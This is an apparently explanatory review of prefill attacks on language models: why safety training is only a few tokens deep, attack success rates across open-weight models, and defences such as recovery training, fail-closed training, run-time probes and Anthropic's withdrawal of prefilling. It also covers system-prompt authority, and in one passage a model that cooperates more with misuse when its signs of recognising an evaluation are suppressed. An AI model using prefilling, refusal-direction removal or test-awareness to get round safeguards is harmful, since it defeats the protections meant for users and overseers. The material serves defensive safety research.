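Supplying the first k tokens of an answer leaves the request and the model's weights unchanged, but it removes the first k factors from the product of token probabilities, however small safety training had made them. If a user only asks the model to begin its answer in a certain way, the model still generates the opening itself and can refuse.

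Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 98% of the time and never reverses that refusal. The other 2% of the time it opens by agreeing, but it still goes on to refuse in 10% of those cases. It therefore complies with 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8% of harmful requests. A caller who supplies the agreeing opening removes the factor of 0.02, and compliance rises to 90%.

If the developer then trains the model until it opens with a refusal 99.8% of the time, ordinary compliance falls tenfold, from 1.8% to 0.18%. Compliance when the opening is prefilled stays at 90%, because that rate depends only on how often the model refuses after an agreeing start. A standard safety test barely measures this, since the model so rarely starts that way on its own.

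### A few tokens deep

These numbers are invented, but Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that real models behave similarly. They use the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that changes a model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of its reply. They compared the aligned versions of a Llama 2 model and a Gemma model, each with about 7 billion parameters, with their base versions, which had no safety training. They tested the models on 330 harmful requests and used GPT-4 to judge the answers.

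The aligned Llama 2 model began 96.1% of its replies with one of two stock refusal phrases, and the aligned Gemma model began 96.7% with a single phrase. When Qi and colleagues started the base models' replies with a refusal phrase, the share of requests that produced harmful output fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama 2, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. Base models learn from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so safety training can get most of its visible effect by changing only how the reply starts.

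To check whether training had really taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the aligned and base models token by token. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If p holds the aligned model's probabilities for the next token and q holds the base model's, then

KL = p(1) ln(p(1)/q(1)) + p(2) ln(p(2)/q(2)) + … + p(n) ln(p(n)/q(n))

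where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. In the earlier example with three tokens, safety training changed the probabilities of an answer, a refusal and anything else from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to about 0.018, 0.980 and 0.002. The divergence at that position is about 1.29.

The comparison also needed harmful replies, which the aligned models almost never write, so the researchers generated them with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They fed each reply to the aligned and base versions of a model, one token at a time, and calculated the divergence between their next-token predictions at every position. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model predicted the next token much as the base model did.

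They then used the same harmful replies for prefilling. Without a supplied opening, the aligned Llama 2 model almost never produced harmful output. With the first five tokens of a harmful reply, the rate was 42.1%. It rose to 51.5% with ten tokens, 56.1% with twenty and 57.0% with forty, so about three-quarters of the effect came from the first five. The rate may have stayed well below 100% partly because some safety training reached further into the reply. Some of the shortfall may also be unrelated to safety, since the base model gave harmful output for only 68.6% of the requests.

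### Why training changes so little after the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute this weakness to the examples that models learn from. People who write sample answers for training don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own replies, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, it gets almost no practice at recovering from a harmful opening. Qi and colleagues also argue that the same shallowness helps explain why fine-tuning removes refusals so easily.

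Training on a complete refusal mainly teaches the model the refusal's first words. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace this to the tendency of language models to continue whatever they have begun. When a model trains on an example, the direct push on the logit of the correct token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. In the three-token example, the base model gives the refusal a probability of 0.245, so the push is 0.755. If the model has already begun to refuse and gives the next word of the refusal a probability of 0.95, the push is only 0.05.

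The researchers measured these probabilities on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of reply, the base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 assigned much higher probabilities to the next token after the first few positions. The average levelled off at around 0.5, which is high for ordinary prose but well below the near-certainty that Lyu and colleagues assume in their proof, so the proof describes an idealised version of the effect. They also argue that depth is only part of the problem, because a model's tendency to continue harmful text can operate at any point in a reply.

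Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches the stronger conclusion that training that scores whole replies for harm provides no signal at positions after the expected harm is settled. Let h(t) be the expected harm of a reply, given its first t tokens. Young proves that the training signal from position t is the average covariance between h(t) and the gradient of the log-probability of the token at that position, which is the change in the weights that would make the token more likely. If every possible next token leaves the expected harm the same, this covariance is zero and training does not favor one token over another. Young calls the point after which this is always true the harm horizon. Past the horizon, more data or longer training with the same objective would not help.

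How far this applies to real models depends on whether the opening fully determines if the reply is harmful. In the invented example it doesn't, because the model goes on to refuse after 10% of the openings in which it agrees. Young's theorem would then allow some training signal after the opening, but the signal would be weak because only 2% of the model's own replies begin by agreeing.

The result may also not apply to every training method. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, but it reports a different pattern for a model that assesses a conversation before deciding. The effect of training on that model was spread over the assessment and peaked around the decision.

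### Fifty open-weight models

The early experiments used small models that are now old. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) describes a much larger test by FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute. It covered 50 open-weight models from six providers, all released in 2025 or earlier. The main test set had 179 clearly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The researchers tried 23 prefilling strategies, with five versions of each for every request.

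Two grading models judged the responses without seeing the supplied openings. One scored how much practical help a response gave, and the other labelled it harmful or not. The main results count a response as a success only if the first grader gave it at least four out of five and the second labelled it harmful. A strategy succeeded on a request if any of its five versions did.

For comparison, Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times without prefilling, the same number as with it (23 × 5). The table gives results for some of the larger models.

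| Model | No prefilling (115 attempts) | Best single strategy (5 attempts) | Any strategy (115 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (0528) | 83.2% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (405B) | 67.0% | 91.1% | 97.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.2% | 73.7% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 8.9% | 91.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 7.3% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, opening placed in its reasoning | 0.6% | 17.3% | 25.1% |

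Prefilling made the most difference to models that were good at refusing ordinary requests. Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking gave a harmful answer to 8.9% of requests when each was tried 115 times, and to all of them when an attacker could use every strategy. DeepSeek-R1 already gave harmful answers to 83.2% of requests through repeated attempts alone, so prefilling could raise its rate much less.

The success rate depended heavily on the choice of opening. The most effective strategy averaged a 73.7% success rate across six large models, while some others averaged less than 20%. A developer who tests a model with only one or two openings could therefore greatly overestimate its safety.

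Larger models were generally no more resistant. In the Llama 3 family, the success rate without prefilling fell from 88.8% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 67.0% for one with 405 billion. With every strategy available, it was 96.6% for the smaller model and 97.2% for the larger. In one family of Qwen reasoning models, the bigger models did worse: the rates were 69.8%, 77.7% and 84.4%, from smallest to largest. Struppek and colleagues think vulnerability depends more on a model's training than on its size.

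### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its working before it gives a final answer, and the caller can supply the start of either. In most of these tests, the researchers placed the opening in the working. Several models wrote harmful material there but refused in the final answer. The study counts these cases as successful attacks, which is reasonable for open-weight models because whoever runs them can read the working.

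Qwen3-Next Thinking and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B resisted better than the others. GPT-OSS-120B usually explained briefly in its reasoning why the request was not allowed, then refused. This protection depended on the reasoning taking place. When the researchers skipped it and supplied the start of the final answer, the best single strategy succeeded on 90.5% of requests, and for every request at least one strategy worked. Almost all strategies also lowered the model's score on a set of mathematics problems, by between 10 and 54 percentage points, though that may not matter much to an attacker who wants facts rather than calculations.

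An opening written specifically for Qwen3-Next Thinking also succeeded more often than the best general strategy, on 54.8% of requests compared with 32.4%.

Some of the apparent resistance comes from the strict grading. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best strategy scored 87.7% under one grader and 97.2% under the other, but no strategy got above 32.4% when both had to agree on the same response. Replies that mix harmful reasoning with a final refusal may be hard to classify consistently. The second grader also readily labeled responses harmful, flagging at least one response to 46.9% of requests to GPT-OSS-120B even without prefilling. The 32.4% figure is best read as a lower bound.

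The requests mostly called for general information and little reasoning, so the study provides less evidence about difficult technical tasks. The researchers also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, but they expect most of them to be, because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions.

An attacker who holds a model's weights could also edit them to remove refusals. Struppek and colleagues tested edited versions of three of the models, which gave harmful answers to between 78.2% and 98.3% of requests. Prefilling had similar success when every strategy was available. For GPT-OSS-120B, a grading model rated the prefilled answers as more detailed than the edited model's in 86.9% of comparisons, but for both Qwen3-Next models it usually rated the edited model's answers as more detailed.

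### The model still registers the harm

Prefilling might interfere with the model's recognition that a request is harmful, or the model might recognise the harm and comply anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that a model's internal state has one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, which lets researchers distinguish these possibilities. Pushing the state along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing whether the model judges the instruction harmful.

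Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, examined refusal and internal recognition of harm under prefilling. The main experiments used four open-weight models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Kwon trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal state at the end of the request and scores it from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Prefilling an agreeing opening cut the refusal rate of the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 100% to 3%. The harmful requests it then answered still had an average harm score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. Across the four models, each model's average score for the harmful requests it answered was between 0.91 and 0.98.

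Kwon acknowledges that the high scores are partly inevitable. These models process text from left to right, so a supplied opening to the reply can't change the internal state already computed at the end of the request. The scores still show that the model strongly represented the request as harmful, and that this was not enough to make it refuse. Attacks that alter the request can work differently. According to *HARC* (2026), they succeed by suppressing the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction before the model writes anything.

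Kwon detected refusals by simple phrase-matching, but a separate check on 50 replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B supports the main result. Of the 48 replies that were not refusals, 45 contained coherent harmful material.

### Bringing refusals back

Kwon next tried to restore refusals by changing the model's internal state during the reply. Using 260 requests, Kwon recorded the model's average state early in an ordinary refusal and early in a prefilled reply, and took the difference. Adding this difference to the early part of prefilled replies to 100 other requests raised the refusal rate from about zero to 74%. A random change of the same size restored no refusals. On a second model, Phi-3-mini, the refusal rate was 69% with the real difference and 2% with a random one.

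The change was also fairly selective, raising refusals of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%. This was an advantage over a cruder experiment, in which Kwon replaced the model's internal state at the start of the reply with one taken from harmful requests. That restored every refusal, but so did a state taken from harmless requests, which suggests that the replacement merely disrupted the prefilled reply.

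The position of the changed tokens also mattered. Changing only the first token of the reply restored 13% of refusals, while changing the first half restored almost as many as changing all of it. That half is a short stretch of text, since the related experiments on position covered only the first 18 tokens the model generated.

These results leave open whether the supplied opening switches off a safety mechanism or simply leads the model to continue from it. Kwon tested this by blocking attention, the process by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Refusals rose from 3% to 24% when the early part of the reply could not attend to the supplied opening, but were at 1% when Kwon blocked the same amount of attention to other text. Kwon then repeated the test on the base version of the model, which had no safety training to switch off. Harmful content fell from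 64% to 25% when the model could not attend to the opening, and stayed at 64% when Kwon blocked attention to other text.

The supplied opening therefore works mainly through ordinary text continuation, as Lyu and colleagues would predict. Once that influence weakens, safety training moves the model only modestly back towards refusal. Blocking attention restored only some refusals, so attention accounts for only part of the effect.

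Kwon's findings refine the 2024 account by Qi and colleagues, which showed that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. First, a model's recognition of harm can be strong even when it has little influence on the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that internal signs of harm, read at specially inserted tokens, became clearer as a harmful reply grew longer. Second, the vulnerable part of the reply is an early stretch of several tokens, so a model that chooses a safe first token may still be vulnerable.

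The evidence for this refinement is still thin. Kwon, an independent researcher, ran most of the experiments with about 100 requests and very small models. Prefilling also worked on two larger models, cutting refusals from 98% to 24% on a 7-billion-parameter model and from 100% to 15% on a 14-billion-parameter one. The attention result held for the 7-billion-parameter base model, but blocking attention did not clearly restore refusals in the version with safety training. Kwon did not test any models as large as those that leading companies deploy.

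## Defending against prefilling: better training or no prefilling

Researchers have tried to make models refuse even after a harmful prefilled opening, either with extra training or by intervening while the model writes. In 2026, Anthropic took the simpler approach of no longer accepting prefilled replies on its new models. This works for models that a provider runs itself, but not for models whose weights anyone can download.

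### Practising recovery

Training includes almost no examples of recovering from a harmful start, so the obvious remedy is to add some. Qi and colleagues proposed this in 2024, along with their account of shallow safety training. Each example contains a harmful request, the first part of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. This directly targets what the model does after a compliant opening, which more ordinary refusal training would not.

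Recovery training helps less as the supplied text gets longer. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested a version of Google's Gemma 2 (9B) trained this way. After 100 tokens of a harmful answer, the model refused about 90% of the time. After 500 tokens, it refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. The ordinary version refused at most 1.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, which the paper presents as a strong example of deeper safety training, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

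Recovery training can also make a model too cautious. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) tested it on five open-weight models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They used 50 requests from XSTest, a benchmark of safe requests that resemble harmful ones. On average, the models answered 92.4% of these requests before the training and 58.8% after it. Llama 3 (8B) dropped from 98% to 26%, while Gemma 2 (9B) still answered every request. But the training also did little to protect Gemma 2 from attacks that work through the prompt.

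### Several independent ways to refuse

Coalson and Hong's own method addresses a different weakness. Many models stop refusing if someone removes the refusal direction from their internal state, even though other features also contribute to refusal. Coalson and Hong call such models fail-open, because a partial failure leads to compliance. They wanted a fail-closed model, which would keep refusing when part of the mechanism failed.

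Their method trains the model in rounds. Suppose the internal state is (3, 4, 5) and refusal depends on the first number. Removing that direction leaves (0, 4, 5), and the model stops refusing. The researchers then train it to refuse while the first number stays at zero, so it has to base refusal on something else. If the next search finds that refusal now depends on the second number, they remove both directions, leaving (0, 0, 5), and train again.

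Real directions rarely line up with single numbers in this way, so the method uses a projection:

h′ = h − Q Qᵀ h

Here h is the internal state, and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the refusal directions found so far. In each of ten rounds, Coalson and Hong also trained the model, with nothing removed from h, to stay close to its original predictions on harmless requests so that it wouldn't learn to refuse everything.

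On Llama 3, this produced the intended redundancy. Removing all ten directions at once raised the success rate on plain harmful requests only from 0% to 1%. When each round of training removed only the latest direction, the final rate was 97%. Six prompt-based attacks had an average success rate of 1.6% against the five fail-closed models.

Prefilling was a harder test. Coalson and Hong supplied the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer and measured how often harmful output followed. Averaged over the five models and all the lengths, the rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. Three of the models had rates of 5.5% or less, but Llama 3 remained between 83.5% and 87.5% and accounts for almost four-fifths of the remaining average.

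Llama 3 also had the lowest average rate of the five against prompt attacks, at 0.5%. So a model can have several independent ways to refuse and still not use them once an answer has begun. This may be because the training data paired each harmful request with a complete refusal, which gave the models no practice at stopping partway through an answer. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may need training aimed specifically at prefilling. They didn't report how recovery training performed on the same prefilling test, so it isn't clear which method protects better.

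The fail-closed models answered an average of 79.6% of the XSTest requests, compared with 58.8% after recovery training. This comparison somewhat favors the fail-closed method, because its training included 200 other XSTest requests. All five were non-reasoning models, and Coalson and Hong note that the method may not apply directly to reasoning models.

### Checking the reply as it grows

A provider can also intervene while the model is running, without changing its weights. Both versions of *Any-Depth Alignment* use the control tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, where safety training has taught models to decide whether to refuse. Inserting these tokens partway through a reply can make the model reconsider what it has written so far.

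In the first version, called rethinking, the software copies the conversation at regular intervals, inserts the control tokens into the copy, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If the new tokens contain a refusal, the software stops the reply and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and the reply continues. The second version reads the model's internal state at the inserted tokens, without generating more text, and passes it to a linear probe that the researchers trained on 30,000 harmless and harmful conversations. If the probe classifies the text as harmful, the software stops the reply.

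After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, rethinking made the ordinary Gemma 2 (9B) refuse in 79.2% to 93.6% of cases, while the probe flagged at least 99.7%. The probe still flagged close to 100% after 2,500 tokens. Rethinking works best on models that already refuse reliably at the start of a reply. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate back above 95% but did worse on a DeepSeek model, where the probe still flagged nearly all cases.

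Each check by the probe takes about 25 milliseconds regardless of the reply's length, whereas a separate safeguard model takes nearly 500 milliseconds to process a 10,000-token reply. A few harmful tokens may still reach the user before a check stops the reply.

### Restoring the refusal signal

*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) changes the model's internal state instead of stopping the reply. It uses the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words an internal state is pushing the model towards. These estimates give one score for refusal, based on words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and another for harm, based on words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". A score of zero is the average for harmless requests.

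Both scores fell over the course of a supplied opening, but the refusal score fell faster. By the end of the opening, the refusal score had dropped to the level of a harmless request, while the harm score remained above that level. This agrees with Kwon's finding that a model can register harm without refusing, and suggests that the remaining harm signal could help restore refusal.

J-Anchor records both scores just before the supplied opening begins. It takes the higher of the two, multiplies it by a fixed strength, and uses the result as a target:

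target = strength × max(refusal score, harm score)

Suppose a request scores 2 for refusal and 3 for harm, and the strength is 2. The target is then 6. If the opening has reduced the refusal score to 0.5, J-Anchor changes the model's internal state to add the missing 5.5. Once the model is writing its own text, J-Anchor acts only when the refusal score falls below its original 2, but it still pushes the score towards 6. The real method does this separately for several components of refusal, in many of the model's layers. With strengths of 2 or 3, it usually pushes refusal well beyond its original level, although Yang and colleagues describe this as restoring refusal.

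A gate leaves the model alone if neither score was high at the start. Removing the gate from Qwen3.5 (4B) hardly affected safety but lowered accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 87% to 43%. Using one target for every request, instead of tailoring it to each, raised the share of safe XSTest requests that the model refused from 6.4% to 42.0%. When Yang and colleagues set the target from the refusal score alone, without the harm score, 20.8% of long prefilling attacks on one benchmark succeeded, compared with none under the full method.

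They also tested both versions of *Any-Depth Alignment* on the same models. In the table, the attack rows show the share of harmful requests that succeeded after a 500-token prefill, and the refusal rows show the share of safe XSTest requests that the model refused without prefilling.

| Model and measure | No defence | Rethinking | Probe | J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B), attacks | 90.4% | 6.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
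| Llama 3.1 (8B), safe requests refused | 7.6% | 40.8% | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, attacks | 92.3% | 0.3% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, safe requests refused | 12.0% | 37.6% | 60.4% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5 (4B), attacks | 91.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5 (4B), safe requests refused | 6.0% | 48.0% | 40.8% | 6.4% |

All three defences stop most of these attacks, so they differ mainly in how many safe requests they block. Yang and colleagues' results for the probe conflict sharply with those in *Any-Depth Alignment*, which reported that the probe wrongly flagged only 0.4% of XSTest requests on Gemma 2 (9B). Part of the gap could arise because *Any-Depth Alignment* counted only the probe's false alarms, while Yang and colleagues counted every refusal, including those the model would have made anyway. That can't explain most of the gap, because without a defence the models refused at most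 12% of these requests. Other possible reasons are that the studies used different models and that Yang and colleagues were testing a competitor's method. A provider would need to measure false alarms on its own model before relying on the probe.

J-Anchor's results also have weak points. On a fourth model, Qwen3 (8B), 11.5% of the long attacks still succeeded. On Gemma 4, pushing the internal state in random directions cut the success rate to 0.3%, almost as low as J-Anchor's own. J-Anchor may therefore work on that model partly by disrupting the reply rather than restoring refusal. Random pushes did much worse on the other three models, where 53.0% to 80.5% of long attacks still succeeded. All four models were small, with about 8 billion parameters or fewer.

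### Anthropic withdraws the feature

In its guidance, Anthropic used to call prefilling a "powerful technique" and recommend it for skipping introductions, producing JSON and keeping a character consistent in role-play. Prefilling was already unavailable with extended thinking, Anthropic's name for a model's reasoning before it answers.

Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, was the first Claude model to drop prefilling. Anthropic told developers that requests with a prefilled reply would return a 400 error, which marks a request as invalid. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, launched on 9 June, also reject prefilled replies, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. Because the caller gets an error instead of a reply, this defence doesn't depend on how well the model refuses, and it can't make the model wrongly refuse ordinary requests.

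Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* suggests a replacement for each common use:

| What customers used prefilling for | What Anthropic recommends |
|---|---|
| Producing JSON or another fixed format | Structured outputs, which make the reply follow a format the customer defines |
| Sorting items into categories | Structured outputs, or a tool that accepts only valid labels |
| Skipping an introduction | A direct instruction in the system prompt |
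| Continuing an interrupted reply | A user message that quotes the end of the reply and asks the model to go on |
| Repeating reminders in a long conversation | Reminders in the user's turn |
| Getting past unnecessary refusals | A clear request, since newer models refuse more appropriately |

Legitimate prefilling is hard to separate from attacks because a customer whose harmless request was refused could use it to get past the refusal exactly as an attacker would. With prefilling withdrawn, the recommended way to continue an interrupted reply is to quote the unfinished text in the user's message. The model then writes the opening of its own reply, which gives it another chance to refuse.

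Anthropic's guide explains that most uses no longer need prefilling because models have become more intelligent and better at following instructions. This explanation does not mention safety, but withdrawing the feature also removed a weakness that safety training had not fixed in Claude Sonnet 4.

Models older than the 4.6 generation still accept prefilling, and the guide still lists one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, as current. The ban on prefilling also covers only the reply the model is about to write, so customers can still supply earlier assistant messages, including ones the model never wrote.

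### The check on altered conversations

A later change restricts some editing of earlier messages, but for a different purpose. When Claude reasons before answering, the API returns the reasoning encrypted in a "thinking block". The customer's software sends the block back with the next request so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. Since Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, the API has checked whether the system prompt, the available tools or any message before the block has changed. If so, it can reject the request.

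Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* presents the check as a protection against distillation, in which a developer trains another model on Claude's output without permission. A caller who edited the conversation before a thinking block could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. Anthropic says a model trained on this reasoning could gain dangerous abilities without Claude's safeguards. Anthropic does not present the check as a defence against attacks on refusals.

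For Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the check applies to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that an older account using that model gets the error only if its owner turns it on. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check applies to every account. The rules also cover customers who use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

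Customers can avoid the error by having the API discard the affected thinking blocks. The request then goes through with the edited conversation but without the reasoning in those blocks. The check therefore protects Claude's reasoning without guaranteeing that the conversation is genuine. It also affects honest customers, because some software shortens old messages or inserts reminders to keep long conversations manageable. Anthropic offers its own tools for both, and warns that discarding thinking blocks can make the model produce many more tokens, which customers pay for.

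### Why open-weight models need a different defence

Removing prefilling can't protect an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model controls the text it receives. A company hosting the model could refuse prefilled requests, but its customers could download the weights and run the model elsewhere.

Run-time defences have the same problem. *Any-Depth Alignment* acknowledges that a user who controls the model can switch off the checks, and the same is true of J-Anchor. These methods make most sense for a provider that wants to keep offering prefilling on its own servers.

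Training is the only defence discussed here that comes with the weights. Fail-closed training also makes it less effective to find and remove a refusal direction, a common way of removing refusals. When Coalson and Hong tried this on four models, an average of about 75% of harmful requests succeeded before fail-closed training and 2.5% after it. But anyone with the weights can also train the model further. In the *Any-Depth Alignment* tests, 50 steps of training on ordinary, harmless instructions reduced the recovery-trained Gemma model's refusal rate after a 100-token opening from 90% to 10%.

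## System prompts and message roles

A system prompt gives a model standing instructions, and developers train models to prioritize those instructions over the user's, which protects a business from its users. But anyone with an API key can write a system prompt, so the same training gives an attacker who opens an account more authority than an ordinary user of a chat product.

### Why system messages outrank users

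Early chat models often gave a user's message, or even text from a web page, as much weight as the system prompt. *The Instruction Hierarchy*, an OpenAI paper by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), compared this to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. It proposed ranking the system message first, then the user, then the output of tools such as web search. Under this ranking, a user could ask a company's car-sales chatbot to speak Spanish, because that fits its instructions, but couldn't turn it into a gardening assistant.

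"The Instruction Hierarchy" trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on compatible and conflicting instructions. The compatible examples split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" across different messages, and the model learned to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When instructions conflicted, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if that was impossible. Resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get past safety training) rose by over 30%, even though the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also became somewhat more likely to ignore or refuse harmless requests.

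This scheme assumed that only the application developer could write the system message. OpenAI has since given the developer's instructions a role of their own, below the system message, which OpenAI reserves for itself. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the resulting rule exactly. Let B be the set of replies still allowed, which at first contains every possible reply. For each role in turn, from system to developer, user and tool, let C be the set of replies that satisfy that role's instructions. Then:

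new B = B ∩ C, if at least one reply is in both sets
new B = B, otherwise

When instructions conflict, the model follows OpenAI's message over the developer's, and the developer's over the user's. If the developer asks for replies only in French and the user asks for English, the model replies in French. Similarly, the model ignores a developer who asks for a password that OpenAI's message forbids revealing. But if OpenAI's message doesn't cover a subject, this rule doesn't block the developer's instruction, however harmful it is, and the model has to rely on its safety training to refuse.

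Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against an attacker model that repeatedly rewrote the lower-ranked message to make it override the higher-ranked one. The average share of replies that followed the higher-ranked instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks. It rose from 84% to 95% in conflicts between the system message and the user, and from 83% to 95% in conflicts between the developer and the user, but stayed at 86% in conflicts between the system message and the developer. An attacker with an API key is in the developer's position, where this training brought no improvement. The 86% figure covers conflicting instructions in general, so the other 14% of replies are not all harmful.

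*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) still describes the ranking as brittle in commercial models, which can give too much weight to a user's request. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that training fixes the roles in advance and that models learn a ranking with fewer than five levels. With so few levels, a well-known company and a newly opened account will normally have the same rank.

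### What a business may change

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, tells them to obey developers and users unless an instruction falls into a category that requires a refusal or a safe answer. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* divides the rules into hard limits, which neither developers nor users can override, and defaults, which they can. For example, a model should refuse to help make a bomb, whoever asks. The rule against abusive language is only a default, so a model should generally agree if a user asks it to roast them.

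Anthropic calls a business that builds on Claude an operator, and ranks the operator's instructions above the user's. According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, the company also trains Claude to resist instructions that appear to work against the user, even when they come from the operator.

### How well harmful system prompts work

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a test in which one AI model probed Mythos 5 in simulated scenarios while another judged the results. The investigating model could write the system prompt, the user's messages and the tool results. Two investigators each worked through about 1,450 scenarios, for about 2,900 investigations in total. One of the scores measures cooperation with harmful developer instructions, and another measures cooperation with instructions to deceive the user.

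Mythos 5 was about as susceptible to misuse overall as Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, and much less susceptible than Claude Sonnet 4.6. This comparison uses average scores on a scale from 1 to 10, which don't measure how often a harmful system prompt succeeds. The judge scored almost every investigation on every kind of behaviour, so the averages include many investigations where the behaviour was unlikely to come up. If 5% of investigations scored 8 for harmful compliance and the rest scored 1, the average would be only 1.35. Anthropic recommends using the scores mainly to compare models.

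A model may also behave better when it suspects a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising an evaluation. According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse. The model might therefore cooperate with these more in real use than in the audits. Alternatively, Anthropic suggests that asking whether a situation is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, which would help it in real use too. Mowshowitz thinks it should not be hard to find out which explanation is right.

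Attacks are harder when separate classifiers also screen the conversation, because a system prompt can't switch them off. Anthropic and Gray Swan, a security company, ran a public competition to defeat Opus 4.8's safeguards against cyberattacks, which were similar to Fable 5's. Participants could write the system prompt. By 5 June 2026, about 100,000 attempts had produced two successes, both on simpler tasks, and no method that worked across tasks. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, so an ordinary API customer would have had some advantages over them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got past Fable 5's safeguards within a few hours to obtain answers to single questions about cyberattacks, but by the time of release it had not reliably got the model to complete longer tasks.

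None of these tests compares the effect of the same harmful instruction in a system prompt and in a user message, so they can't show how much difference the system prompt's higher rank makes.

### Protections that exist only in the provider's prompt

Models give system prompts priority, so a provider can use one to make its own product safer. Guo and colleagues put a written safety policy in the system prompt and found that their extra training cut unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%. But a policy in a prompt protects only the conversations that include it. Anthropic adds long-standing instructions to claude.ai, its consumer chat product, that API customers do not receive. Its tests of Fable 5 show how much these instructions can matter.

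| Test of Claude Fable 5 | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to single harmful requests, all topics | 96.94% | 98.51% |
| Safe replies to single risky requests about disordered eating | 97.88% | 99.67% |
| Appropriate conduct throughout conversations about suicide and self-harm | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) |
| Appropriate conduct throughout conversations about child safety | 88% (±5) | 96% (±3) |
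| Safe replies to single harmful requests about elections | 99.33% | 100% |
| Harmless requests refused, all topics | 0.01% | 0.49% |

The largest gap is in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The margins of error are wide, and if they are 95% intervals, they imply only about 50 conversations in each test. But the two ranges are far apart, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The weakness appeared mainly over longer conversations. For single requests on the same subject, Fable 5 gave safe replies 99.34% of the time even without a system prompt.

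Anthropic's reviewers found that the model had become more likely to introduce diagnoses the user hadn't mentioned and to suggest substitutes for self-harm, although clinicians dispute whether suggesting them is good practice. Anthropic updated the claude.ai system prompt before release, and the model did both less often. The prompt was less effective at stopping the model from endorsing self-harm as a way to cope. Anthropic concluded that the updates had largely fixed these regressions and planned to address them in training for future models.

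The election result is almost no evidence that the system prompt makes a difference. The test had 300 harmful requests, so the 99.33% score over the API means two failures, compared with none on claude.ai. If the system prompt made no difference, two failures would both fall in the same setting about half the time. Mythos 5, which has the same weights, also scored 100% over the API without a system prompt. Even a perfect score on 300 requests is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%.

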